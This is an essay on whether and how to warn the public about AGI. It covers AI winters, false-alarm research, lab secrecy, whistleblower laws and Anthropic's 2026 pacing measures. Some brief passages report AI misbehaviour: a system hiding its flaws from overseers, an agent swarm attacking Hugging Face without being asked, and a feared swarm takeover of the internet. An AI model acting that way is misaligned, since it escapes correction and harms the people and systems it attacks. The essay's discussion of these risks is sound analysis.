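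His best example is a 1970 Life magazine article by Brad Darrach, which quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and suggested that the robot Shakey could almost explore the moon alone, though it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky may have remembered his own views too favorably, but the quotation is poor evidence that researchers overclaimed, and it suggests instead that a journalist can create an expectation without much help from them.

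Muehlhauser is less convincing about Simon's 1960 prediction. He doubts that Simon meant machines as capable as people, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face services. But people can have a comparative advantage in work that a machine is able to do, if the machine is even more useful elsewhere. So Simon could still have meant machines as capable as people.

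Many researchers never shared this optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Some of them may have grown more cautious by then, so we can't tell from the survey what the field believed in 1958. But some prominent people had doubts early on. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and helped to organise the Dartmouth conference, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". At a 1961 panel, John McCarthy, another organiser of the conference, told John Pierce of Bell Labs that Pierce's general picture of computing was almost completely false. Pierce, who admitted he was no expert on computers, answered that he was "not at all converted".

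Most early papers on AI gave no forecast. A few famous people made the claims the field became known for, while sceptics like Shannon had less reason to publish a date.

Some funders believed the optimists, or at least acted as if they did. *Man and Machine* (2013) attributes the heavy early spending by DARPA, the US military's research agency, partly to the Cold War and partly to the pioneers' highly optimistic claims. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told Fortune in 1982 that when money was scarce researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". The damage is therefore hard to estimate, because if exaggeration helped bring in the money, the field would never have had some of the funding it later lost.

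### Why the money went

The history of machine translation fits the credibility argument well. In 1966 a US government advisory committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was likely to soon. The government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. Lighthill's review also fits, because he explicitly compared results with promises.

The American cuts of the 1970s are harder to explain. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which pushed DARPA to pay for research with a direct military purpose. That would have hurt open-ended AI research even if its leaders had made modest claims. But Mitchell points to a 1973 Defense Department study that was as negative as Lighthill's, and she says that funding then fell sharply in both countries.

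The reason for even a single funding cut can be in dispute. In 1971 DARPA began funding a group of laboratories to work on speech recognition, and it later withdrew the money. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018) blames disappointing results. Ron Ohlander, a DARPA official, said in 1984 that the agency had given up the programme in favour of newer projects and that most of DARPA's AI funding had survived. His account was second-hand, and he was trying to reassure an audience that depended on DARPA, so it isn't decisive either.

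Historians disagree about whether there was a general AI winter in the 1970s. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" and says that the promise of applications kept overall funding up. Muehlhauser did not study changes in budgets, and the histories are mostly accounts of particular decisions. Those accounts are good evidence that failed promises cost the field money in Britain and in machine translation, but for American AI as a whole they show only that failed promises were one of several causes of lost funding.

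The harm done by a premature claim is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the same researchers had described the same work soberly, and nobody has measured that difference. Many early methods failed on realistic problems, and a funder may drop a method that doesn't work even if nobody boasted about it.

### The 1984 panel

Expert systems had made AI fashionable again by 1984. One of them, R1, configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Japan had announced its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers, and DARPA had responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative. Some older researchers discussed their unease about all this at the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the transcript as *The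 Dark Ages of AI*.

Drew McDermott of Yale University opened by describing a worst case five years ahead. In it, the Strategic Computing Initiative collapses because its autonomous vehicles fail to roll. The Fifth Generation achieves nothing, and the Japanese government gets out of computing. Every start-up fails, big companies lose interest, nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott said some people called this an "AI Winter". He thought it unlikely but wanted his colleagues to prevent it by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

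Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for Science magazine, had just come from a seminar where members of the public discussed AI, and their fears seemed to him as exaggerated as their hopes. They worried that computers would spy on them, take their jobs and make them cogs in a vast machine. He didn't think these fears were groundless, though, and he told researchers to address them instead of dismissing worried people as neurotic. The argument about funding leaves out the harm such fears can do. A false announcement that machines can match people may frighten someone out of a career that was safe.

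Roger Schank, also of Yale, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He worried much more about large companies, which were setting up AI groups whose members had often done little more than read a book on the subject. When those groups failed to deliver, he expected company presidents to complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and the government to cut AI funding in response. Schank, who admitted that he had promised too much himself, wanted researchers to ask any company starting an AI project, "When do you expect what?"

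John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had built R1, doubted that disappointment leads people to withdraw support. He considered four things customers might be wrong about: which tasks AI could do, how much training its builders needed, how often projects succeeded, and whether a working system would make errors. In each case he expected customers to become better informed rather than withdraw, as long as a fair share of the projects were useful. An audience member objected that companies with barely trained staff had very high expectations.

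The outcome was closer to Drew McDermott's worst case than he had expected. DARPA ended the Strategic Computing Initiative, Japan stopped funding the Fifth Generation project when it missed its goals, and a new AI winter began in the late 1980s. Mitchell writes that machine learning researchers were quick to distinguish their work from the discredited field of AI. But some of the best-known start-ups lasted until the late 1990s or beyond.

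Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, concludes that AI researchers should be careful about their claims, because excitement about expert systems overrode sober analysis and led to an AI winter. His own history suggests that excitement was only part of the cause. Expert systems gave unreliable answers at the edge of their knowledge, were expensive to maintain, and often handled only a small part of a professional's job. Cheaper general-purpose workstations also overtook the special machines that ran them, and more modest claims in 1984 would not have protected the manufacturers from that. *NLP Meets the World* summarises an account by the computer scientist James Hendler, who adds that AI researchers "disowned" expert systems although industry was using them successfully, and so the field gave up credit for work that had succeeded.

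John McDermott was partly right about the technology. Companies built rule-based processing into Oracle's databases and other ordinary software, so customers kept using the useful part of the technology after they stopped using its name.

The second AI winter is also weaker evidence about claims of AGI than people often think. Muehlhauser found that the hype of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial products. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. Investors were disappointed by products they had bought, but a vague promise of AGI may never fail as clearly as those products did.

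Researchers could sometimes get money without hype. In 1987 and 1988 DARPA interviewed hundreds of people for a study of neural networks and produced a 600-page report that was cautious about the excitement over them. According to *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), the agency deliberately presented the report as a dispassionate case for military funding.

### Crying wolf

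A premature claim might also make people ignore a later warning that is true. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but held back the full version, saying that people might use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released a small version at once and larger ones over the following months. News stories described the model as too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and crying wolf. In November, OpenAI released the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

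OpenAI had not claimed AGI, and it's hard to say whether its warning was a false alarm. The absence of misuse doesn't refute the warning that misuse was possible, and the delay may have prevented some. The episode didn't deter investors, since Microsoft put a billion dollars into OpenAI that July. Critics mainly worried that people would take the next warning less seriously, and there is much better data on that from weather forecasting.

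About 75% of the US National Weather Service's tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warning. People in tornado country still take shelter, which suggests that false alarms don't quickly destroy trust.

The most worrying evidence comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, in which Simmons and Sutter compared areas with different false-alarm ratios while holding other factors constant. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. These effects are large, but they counted casualties and did not observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

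For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people, within a month of a tornado warning, what they had actually done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. The raw correlations were very weak, and the researchers urge caution about the result. In their statistical model, the coefficient for the false-alarm ratio was −0.020. If they measured that ratio in percentage points, an increase of ten points would multiply the odds of acting by about 0.82, which would lower a 50% chance of acting to 45%.

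They also found that about 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and that their county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict their ratings after controlling for other factors. If people don't notice most false alarms, it's hard to see how those alarms could make them distrust the next warning, as they do in the fable. Perhaps counties with many false alarms differ in some other way.

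*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports no such effect in four surveys of residents of the south-eastern United States, with more than 4,000 participants. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. Lim and colleagues conclude that fears that false alarms make the public complacent may be overblown.

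An experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect, though the stakes are lower. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with a large penalty if they did nothing and the roads froze. A computer aid advised them, giving some groups more false alarms than others. The cry-wolf effect was significant and moderate in size, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. Adding a probability to the forecast improved compliance and decisions.

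Trying to avoid false alarms can also do harm. Lim and colleagues report that American forecasters put more emphasis on reducing them from 2012. The false-alarm ratio then fell, but forecasters also detected a smaller share of tornadoes and gave less warning. According to Lim and colleagues, *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered people's trust in the weather service and their intention to respond to future tornadoes.

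The effect of repeated false alarms depends heavily on how much each one reduces the response. Suppose that everyone responds to the first alarm and that each false alarm cuts the response by a fifth. Then 80% respond after one false alarm, 64% after two and 51% after three. If each false alarm cuts the response by only 5%, 86% still respond after three, and it takes about 14 to halve the response. In general, if each false alarm cuts the response by a fraction d, the share left after n of them is (1 − d)ⁿ.

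The tornado surveys fit better with a small d, or with trust that recovers between alarms. But a large loss is possible in some places. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that in the town of Carnation, after repeated false alarms, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the alarm sounded and found that nobody else had come.

These numbers don't apply directly to AGI. A tornado warning comes from one official source, tells people what to do and proves right or wrong within hours. Claims of AGI come from many people, rarely call for any particular action and may stay in dispute for years. That delay could protect someone who makes a false claim, because listeners may have forgotten who made it by the time they can tell it was false. It could also let several false claims build up before anyone corrects the first. Openness about a mistake probably helps in either case.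 *False alarms and near misses* (UCL Warning Research Centre, 2023) advises warning agencies that transparency can reduce scepticism and strengthen trust in both the message and its source.

### Who pays

The arithmetic assumes that listeners blame every false alarm on the same source. If they judge each speaker separately, a false alarm damages only the claimant's credibility. But if they blame the whole field, and each false alarm drives away a fifth of the remaining audience, ten people who raise one each leave only 11% of the audience for the eleventh, who may be right. Each of the ten bears a small part of the harm and may keep all of the publicity. A company that gains investors from a premature claim therefore has little reason to hold back for the sake of researchers elsewhere.

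The early record looks more like blame shared across the field. Simon and Newell won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 1975, eight years after their chess prediction failed, and Simon won a Nobel prize in economics in 1978. Meanwhile, Britain withdrew support from whole departments, including researchers who had made no promises. The US government cancelled careful translation projects along with extravagant ones. Ben Goertzel and others who wanted to build thinking machines still faced ridicule in the 1990s, although most had been children or not yet born when Simon gave his talk.

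Governments mattered most as funders in the 1970s, but a loss of confidence now would start with companies and their shareholders, much as Schank feared. Senator cites estimates that annual commercial investment in expert systems was about $1 billion in 1985, while corporate investment in AI was more than $252 billion in 2024. University researchers could still suffer, since past busts, according to Senator, reduced research funding along with commercial investment. He also allows that the present boom could deflate slowly or turn out to be justified. If the promised machines arrive soon enough, a premature claim may do its maker almost no harm.

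False claims do the most harm to people who later make true ones, and those people usually had no part in the false claims. Rosenblatt's admirers expected conscious machines far too soon, but they were right that networks loosely modelled on the brain could learn from examples. Minsky and Papert's proof and the weak computers of the time would have slowed that work anyway. Still, someone who proposed a better neural network in the 1970s had to persuade funders who had already heard that such machines would soon walk and talk.

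## The case against staying silent

A researcher who says nothing can't raise a false alarm, but if AGI really is close, that silence leaves everyone else less time to prepare. Some people conclude that anyone who believes AGI is near owes the public a statement, even if they might be wrong. They also doubt that waiting will ever make it safe to speak.

### Waiting for an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave the best-known version of this doubt in *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He starts with an experiment, published in 1968, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students sitting with two actors who pretended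 not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person acts calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same.

A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false. But everybody hears the alarm and knows that everybody else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. Yudkowsky predicts that there will be no such signal for AGI until a working AGI exists. He expects any earlier sign to be arguable, and experts who remember the AI winters to fear looking foolish if they react to it.

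Yudkowsky once watched a panel of famous researchers agree that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a high score on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. Yudkowsky concluded that people who struggle to say what is impossible in two years have little basis for saying what is impossible in ten. He also cites a survey, led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, in which 352 machine learning researchers gave even odds that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply within 121 years. A random subset, who were asked about every "task" instead, said 44 years.

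Even the people closest to an invention can misjudge how soon it will arrive. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran one. Yudkowsky chose these cases, and Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky made the opposite mistake, expecting advances too soon. Still, the two cases show that "I don't see how to do it" is poor evidence that something is decades off, even when a leading expert says it.

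Yudkowsky wanted people to start working on AGI safety at once, but he did not ask anyone to announce AGI, and he hoped that the leading project would not publish its theories. An argument for a duty to speak must add that an expert's silence influences other people, who take it as evidence that nothing is wrong. This applies more to well-known researchers than to little-known ones.

Part of the essay has held up well. Machines now hold sensible conversations and win unfamiliar games, yet researchers still disagree about whether AGI is near. Yudkowsky made an exception for a working AGI, but if GPT-6 Astra is AGI, as Greg Brockman believes, even that has not produced agreement. The prediction about embarrassment looks worse, since the heads of the largest laboratories now talk about AGI freely. But Yudkowsky allowed that the signs might become blatant enough for this very near the end, which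 makes his theory hard to refute.

### How concern spreads without an alarm

Grace (2021) doubts that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky supposes. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, an alarm was also ringing, and the people sitting with actors stayed where they were. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and left quickly when a person in a vest gave them. Alarms also wake sleeping people, and institutions such as universities make students leave when one rings.

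She thinks people usually become worried gradually. When there might be a fire, one person asks whether anyone can smell something, another says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Each step makes the next one less embarrassing. Scientists and governments acted on the ozone hole and the risks of recombinant DNA in roughly this way, without any single event that convinced everybody. She concludes that people should weigh the evidence as it arrives, correct for a likely bias towards inaction, and not rush into action merely because no alarm will ever ring.

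Grace is not sure that shame explains the smoke experiment. In an earlier study by Latané and Darley, people were slower to help someone having a seizure when they thought others could hear it too, even though those others could not see how they responded. The students who ignored the smoke said they had decided it was steam, smog or a "truth gas". Groups might also judge danger correctly more often than nervous individuals do, and the experiment can't rule this out because there was no fire.

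She suggests practical remedies. People build fire alarms, so they could build one for AI by choosing measurable thresholds in advance and getting some authority to agree on what should happen when a system crosses them. Researchers can collect evidence, such as a survey, that a worried person can cite instead of relying on their own unease. They can also raise a worry with one colleague before raising it with a group.

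Grace's account may fit AI less well than it fits ozone, because CFCs did their damage over decades and people had time to persuade one another. She admits in a footnote that she expects the moment for coordinated action on AI to come later than she would like, and suspects it will be too late. Her reply weakens the claim that people are paralysed, but it doesn't show that they will act fast enough. It also makes speaking up easier, since a researcher can do some good with a modest remark, without proclaiming that AGI is coming.

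### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science use the term inductive risk for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner's 1953 paper *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* argued that this risk forces scientists to make ethical decisions. No amount of evidence completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more certainty that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

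Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and had to decide that the evidence for it was good enough. Rudner is right about the logic, but Jeffrey's advice is still useful for AGI. "I think there is a 10% chance of AGI within three years" is easier to defend than "AGI is coming", and more useful to listeners.

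Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 and extended it to the choices scientists make before they reach a conclusion. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats given dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting more of the borderline slides as cancer raises more false alarms but misses fewer real cases. The ARC Prize Foundation faced a similar choice when it decided which of Astra's two scores to treat as the standard one. Douglas later added the limit that scientists may let the consequences of a mistake affect how much evidence they demand, but may not treat their wish for a claim to be true or false as evidence.

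The break-even calculation for false alarms and misses applies the same idea, and it gives a rule for warnings. Let p be the probability that AGI is near, B the benefit of a true warning and C the cost of a false one. Warning is better than silence when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (B + C)

If B is 20 and C is 1, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. If C is 5, perhaps because false alarms damage trust, the threshold rises to 5/25, or 20%. Someone who puts the probability at 10% should speak in the first case and keep quiet in the second.

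The formula has several gaps:

- It assumes that somebody acts on the warning. If the chance of that is only one in ten, B falls from 20 to 2, and with C at 1 the threshold rises from about 5% to 33%.
- It treats the choice as now or never. A researcher who can run a decisive test next week should often wait for it, unless a week matters.
- It ignores what other people are already saying. The thousandth person to give a warning adds less than the first.
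- It adds up gains and losses without asking who gets them, although the person who speaks may lose a job so that strangers can be safer.

A low threshold also produces many false warnings. If people speak whenever they put the probability at 5% or higher, and their estimates are accurate, about 19 of every 20 warnings given right at the threshold will be false. That may be worth accepting when the danger is large. But the public has to know that these warnings are given at a probability of 5%, or each false one will look like incompetence.

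### Short timelines in private

The formula also treats a true warning as helpful, but some people have kept quiet because they thought a true warning would do harm. In 2025 Yudkowsky publicly complained that Open Philanthropy, which had funded much of the work on AI safety, had put its reputation behind forecasts that placed powerful AI too far in the future. The best known was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who worked there. Her median estimate for the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, was 2050.

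During the argument that followed, one person recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers or worked with closely. The speakers took seriously the possibility that AGI would arrive soon. They asked the audience to keep this private because they feared that others would conclude that AI was important to get into, but not that it was dangerous. The person recalling the talk would not name the speakers or give details, so the story is weak evidence about Open Philanthropy.

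Defenders of Open Philanthropy answered that many of its staff had expected AI sooner than the public forecasts suggested, and that most of its AI safety money had gone to work aimed at those earlier dates. They also denied that Open Philanthropy had held back a later report on how fast AI might take off, which came out about two months after ChatGPT. An engineer who worked on the report said the basic model had existed since December 2021, and that its author spent the next year adding features, collecting feedback and checking the results.

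Checking a report for a year isn't concealment. But if the defenders are right about the staff, outsiders could read the 2050 estimate without being able to see that many people inside the organisation disagreed with it and were spending money accordingly. The organisation could have told them this without revealing anything technical.

Even so, the worry behind the 2018 request was reasonable. Suppose a true warning does 20 units of good by helping people prepare, but 15 units of harm by drawing more companies into a race. The net benefit is 5, and with C at 1, the probability needed to justify speaking rises to about 17%. If the harm is greater than 20, no probability is high enough. This reason for silence was stronger in 2018 than it is now, because companies hardly need anyone to tell them that AI is important.

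Yudkowsky does not want everyone to publish a date. In the same discussion he criticised the title of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027, because he thought its makers would lose credibility if 2027 passed without AGI. Members of the team replied that they had offered a plausible scenario and had clearly said it was not a confident prediction. Another participant thought that people who believe AGI is so close should say so loudly, partly so that everyone can correct them when it doesn't happen. That is a good argument for giving dates, but only if the people who give them admit it when they are wrong.

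### AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on *AI 2027*, once thought that openness about AGI would be harmful because it would speed up a race that someone careless might win. He explains why he changed his mind in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task, a higher standard than most. He guesses that the public usually hears of an advanced capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen this delay while they use the system to build better ones, because they fear a public backlash, competitors and a government shutdown.

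A few dozen people would then have to decide whether the most powerful AI in the world was trustworthy. Kokotajlo worries most about failures in which a system tries to stop people from noticing and fixing what is wrong with it, since even one could be catastrophic. A small group under pressure might miss such a failure, or might prefer not to see it. If the system turned out to be obedient, the same group would have enormous power. Kokotajlo also expects that the project would bring in the White House, and that the president would then see an employee who reported a danger as a traitor rather than as someone giving a warning.

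His answer to his own earlier fear is that the race is happening anyway and that rival governments will find out through spies. The Manhattan Project, he notes, kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He would still keep the model itself out of public hands, and proposes that companies:

- promise not to train AGI in secret;
- publish their best internal test results once their systems reach certain scores;
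- give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally;
- publish a "safety case", a document that explains why they think they are not endangering the public, and let employees criticise it openly.

Test scores are a good trigger because a company couldn't escape the duty by denying that its system was AGI. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes is a small example of the gap he describes, since the system behind it was more capable than anything the company had released. OpenAI told the public, but it chose when.

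The argument depends heavily on the claim that rivals already know. If they don't, disclosure may show them that a goal is within reach, and that alone can save them years. Kokotajlo concedes that bad actors would learn some things sooner, and he is not confident in his conclusions. Still, his proposals rely on a distinction people often miss, that the public can know what a system can do without knowing how to build it.

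### The right to warn

Employees would be the people best placed to warn anyone about a secret project. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them withheld their names. The group pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers of AI don't involve breaking the law. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, to give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to support open criticism as long as it protected trade secrets. They also asked companies not to punish employees who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

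When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI later said it would not take them away.

California then wrote part of this into law with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also summarize for the state how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law protects employees who work on such risks if they report a serious danger to their managers or the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reports.

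New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Unlike California's law, it has no whistleblower section, so employees depend on New York's general labour law, which protects people who report a substantial danger to public health or safety.

Neither law requires a company to say that it has built AGI, and neither uses the term to trigger any duty. California's reports on internal models come closest to what Kokotajlo wants, but they go to officials, not the public. An employee who believed AGI was near but saw no particular danger in it would get little help from either law. The 2024 letter went further and asked for protection for people who tell the public.

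In terms of the formula, such laws lower the personal risk of speaking. More employees will then speak at lower probabilities, so there will be more true warnings and more mistaken ones. Each warning will also be slightly weaker evidence than one from somebody who risked everything. The laws are still worthwhile if an official can look into the reports quietly, because a false alarm that reaches only an investigator does much less harm than a public one.

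In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that 1,224 employees of leading laboratories signed a 2026 letter calling for the ability to "pace the frontier", and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The increase from thirteen signatures in 2024 looks a good deal like the gradual escalation that Grace described, although signing is also much safer when the employer agrees.

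### The warnings of 2026

The heads of the laboratories also gave warnings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, began the year with a 38-page essay about the "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-scale damage. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in The Lord of the Rings who takes a day to say hello.

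In September, Amodei published his most influential warning, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

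Amodei proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries then coordinate on safety standards and speed, and that governments finally try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also agreed, but said research itself was unlikely to slow down.

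Critics noticed the timing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, found that readings of the essay ranged from a marketing ploy to a plan far too weak for the danger. Quartz had already described the January essay as partly "a positioning statement".

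A chief executive who says that his technology may soon be too powerful to control is also saying that it is very powerful, and customers and investors may hear mostly the second part. Rules that only rich companies can afford to follow would also keep out smaller competitors. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and trying to capture its regulators.

In the formula, a speaker who profits from a warning even when it is false has a personal C of zero or less, so his warning deserves as much skepticism as an estate agent's assurance that a roof is sound. Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine but still doesn't want him to set the pace.

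### What a warning costs the person who gives it

A sacrifice is better evidence that a company believes its own warning than an essay is, as long as a company that didn't believe the warning wouldn't have made the same sacrifice. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) claimed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and he announced several new measures. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than a hundred others to follow. After it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more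 capable. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, have had almost the same access as employees since mid-October.

| Measure | Likely cost to Anthropic | How outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Some secrecy and staff time | METR could report what it finds |
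| Pretraining delay of six weeks or more | Part of a short lead over rivals | Hard without the original schedule |
| 14-day wait | Two weeks of help from each new leading model | The evaluators could confirm it |
| Staff moved to safety | Fewer people improving models | Hard from outside |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Nothing until a law passes, and rivals would have to wait too | A regulator would check it |

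Amodei called Anthropic's delay "very substantial", because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, notes that Google had released four new models since mid-October. If the schedule was real, Anthropic gave up something valuable. But only insiders know whether the company would have been ready to start in November, and Mynavi News reports that smaller research projects continued during the delay.

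The 14-day wait is much less impressive beside the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. An innocent explanation is that a company that waits alone lets its rivals catch up, a disadvantage that a law would remove. But one would expect the same gap from a company that wanted credit for restraint while giving up little, so the gap doesn't help much in deciding which explanation is right.

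Investors were not alarmed by the news. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares, which the company had just sold to the public at $83, rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading. Amodei also mentioned in the essay that Claude had sped up the company's work on replacing outside software with its own, and Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. So the warning did advertise the product, whether or not he meant it to. The rise in Anthropic's shares doesn't prove that the delay cost the company nothing, since investors may have expected something worse or liked the news about software.

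People who fear AI most were not satisfied either. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it hurts the company. The November measures fit that description. They go beyond a sincere-sounding essay, but most required so little sacrifice that a company with mixed motives could have taken them.

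A commitment that hurts the company and that outsiders can check would be better evidence. Anthropic could let METR publish its findings without the company's approval, or state in advance which test results would stop a release. Amodei could restate his fear about the next 6 to 12 months as a prediction that might prove wrong, because saying what a swarm "could" do commits him to very little. He has also said that Anthropic will postpone pretraining again if its security and safety measures are not good enough in January. If that happens while Google and OpenAI keep releasing models, it will be much harder to call the warning an advertisement.

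## Whom to tell, and what to withhold, if the method might work

Anthropic gave its warnings as a large company with working systems. But if an engineer who works alone thinks she has found a design for AGI, few people will believe her warning unless she includes the design, which someone may then build.

A researcher who thinks her method might work can say that a path to AGI exists, describe the path, or demonstrate a system built on it. If she is unknown, a bare statement reveals almost nothing, because many people say the same. A description reveals the design and any mistakes a reader might spot in it. She can demonstrate what a system does without revealing its method, but the demonstration still has to pass the checks that any striking result needs.

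### Information that can do harm

Philosophers have a name for the danger that worries her. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and either causes harm or helps someone to cause it. Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, sorted these hazards partly by what spreads:

- A data hazard comes from details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus.
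- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. A capable developer can work out the rest.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something that is already public, because an adversary who faces thousands of possibilities learns which one to try.

The engineer's code would be a data hazard if the design worked. A single sentence telling people which two known methods to combine could be an idea hazard. If both methods and their combination were already published, she might still create an attention hazard by saying this was the combination that mattered.

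Even if the method stays secret, a demonstration can do harm. Bostrom points out that merely showing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes others more likely to succeed in building one. The large laboratories would probably learn less from a demonstration of AGI, since they already spend as if AGI were possible. But they would learn whose work to copy, or whom to hire.

Hinting is also risky, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Saying "I know how to build AGI, but it's too dangerous to tell you" is therefore a poor compromise, since it leads others to search for the method if the speaker is credible and persuades nobody if she isn't.

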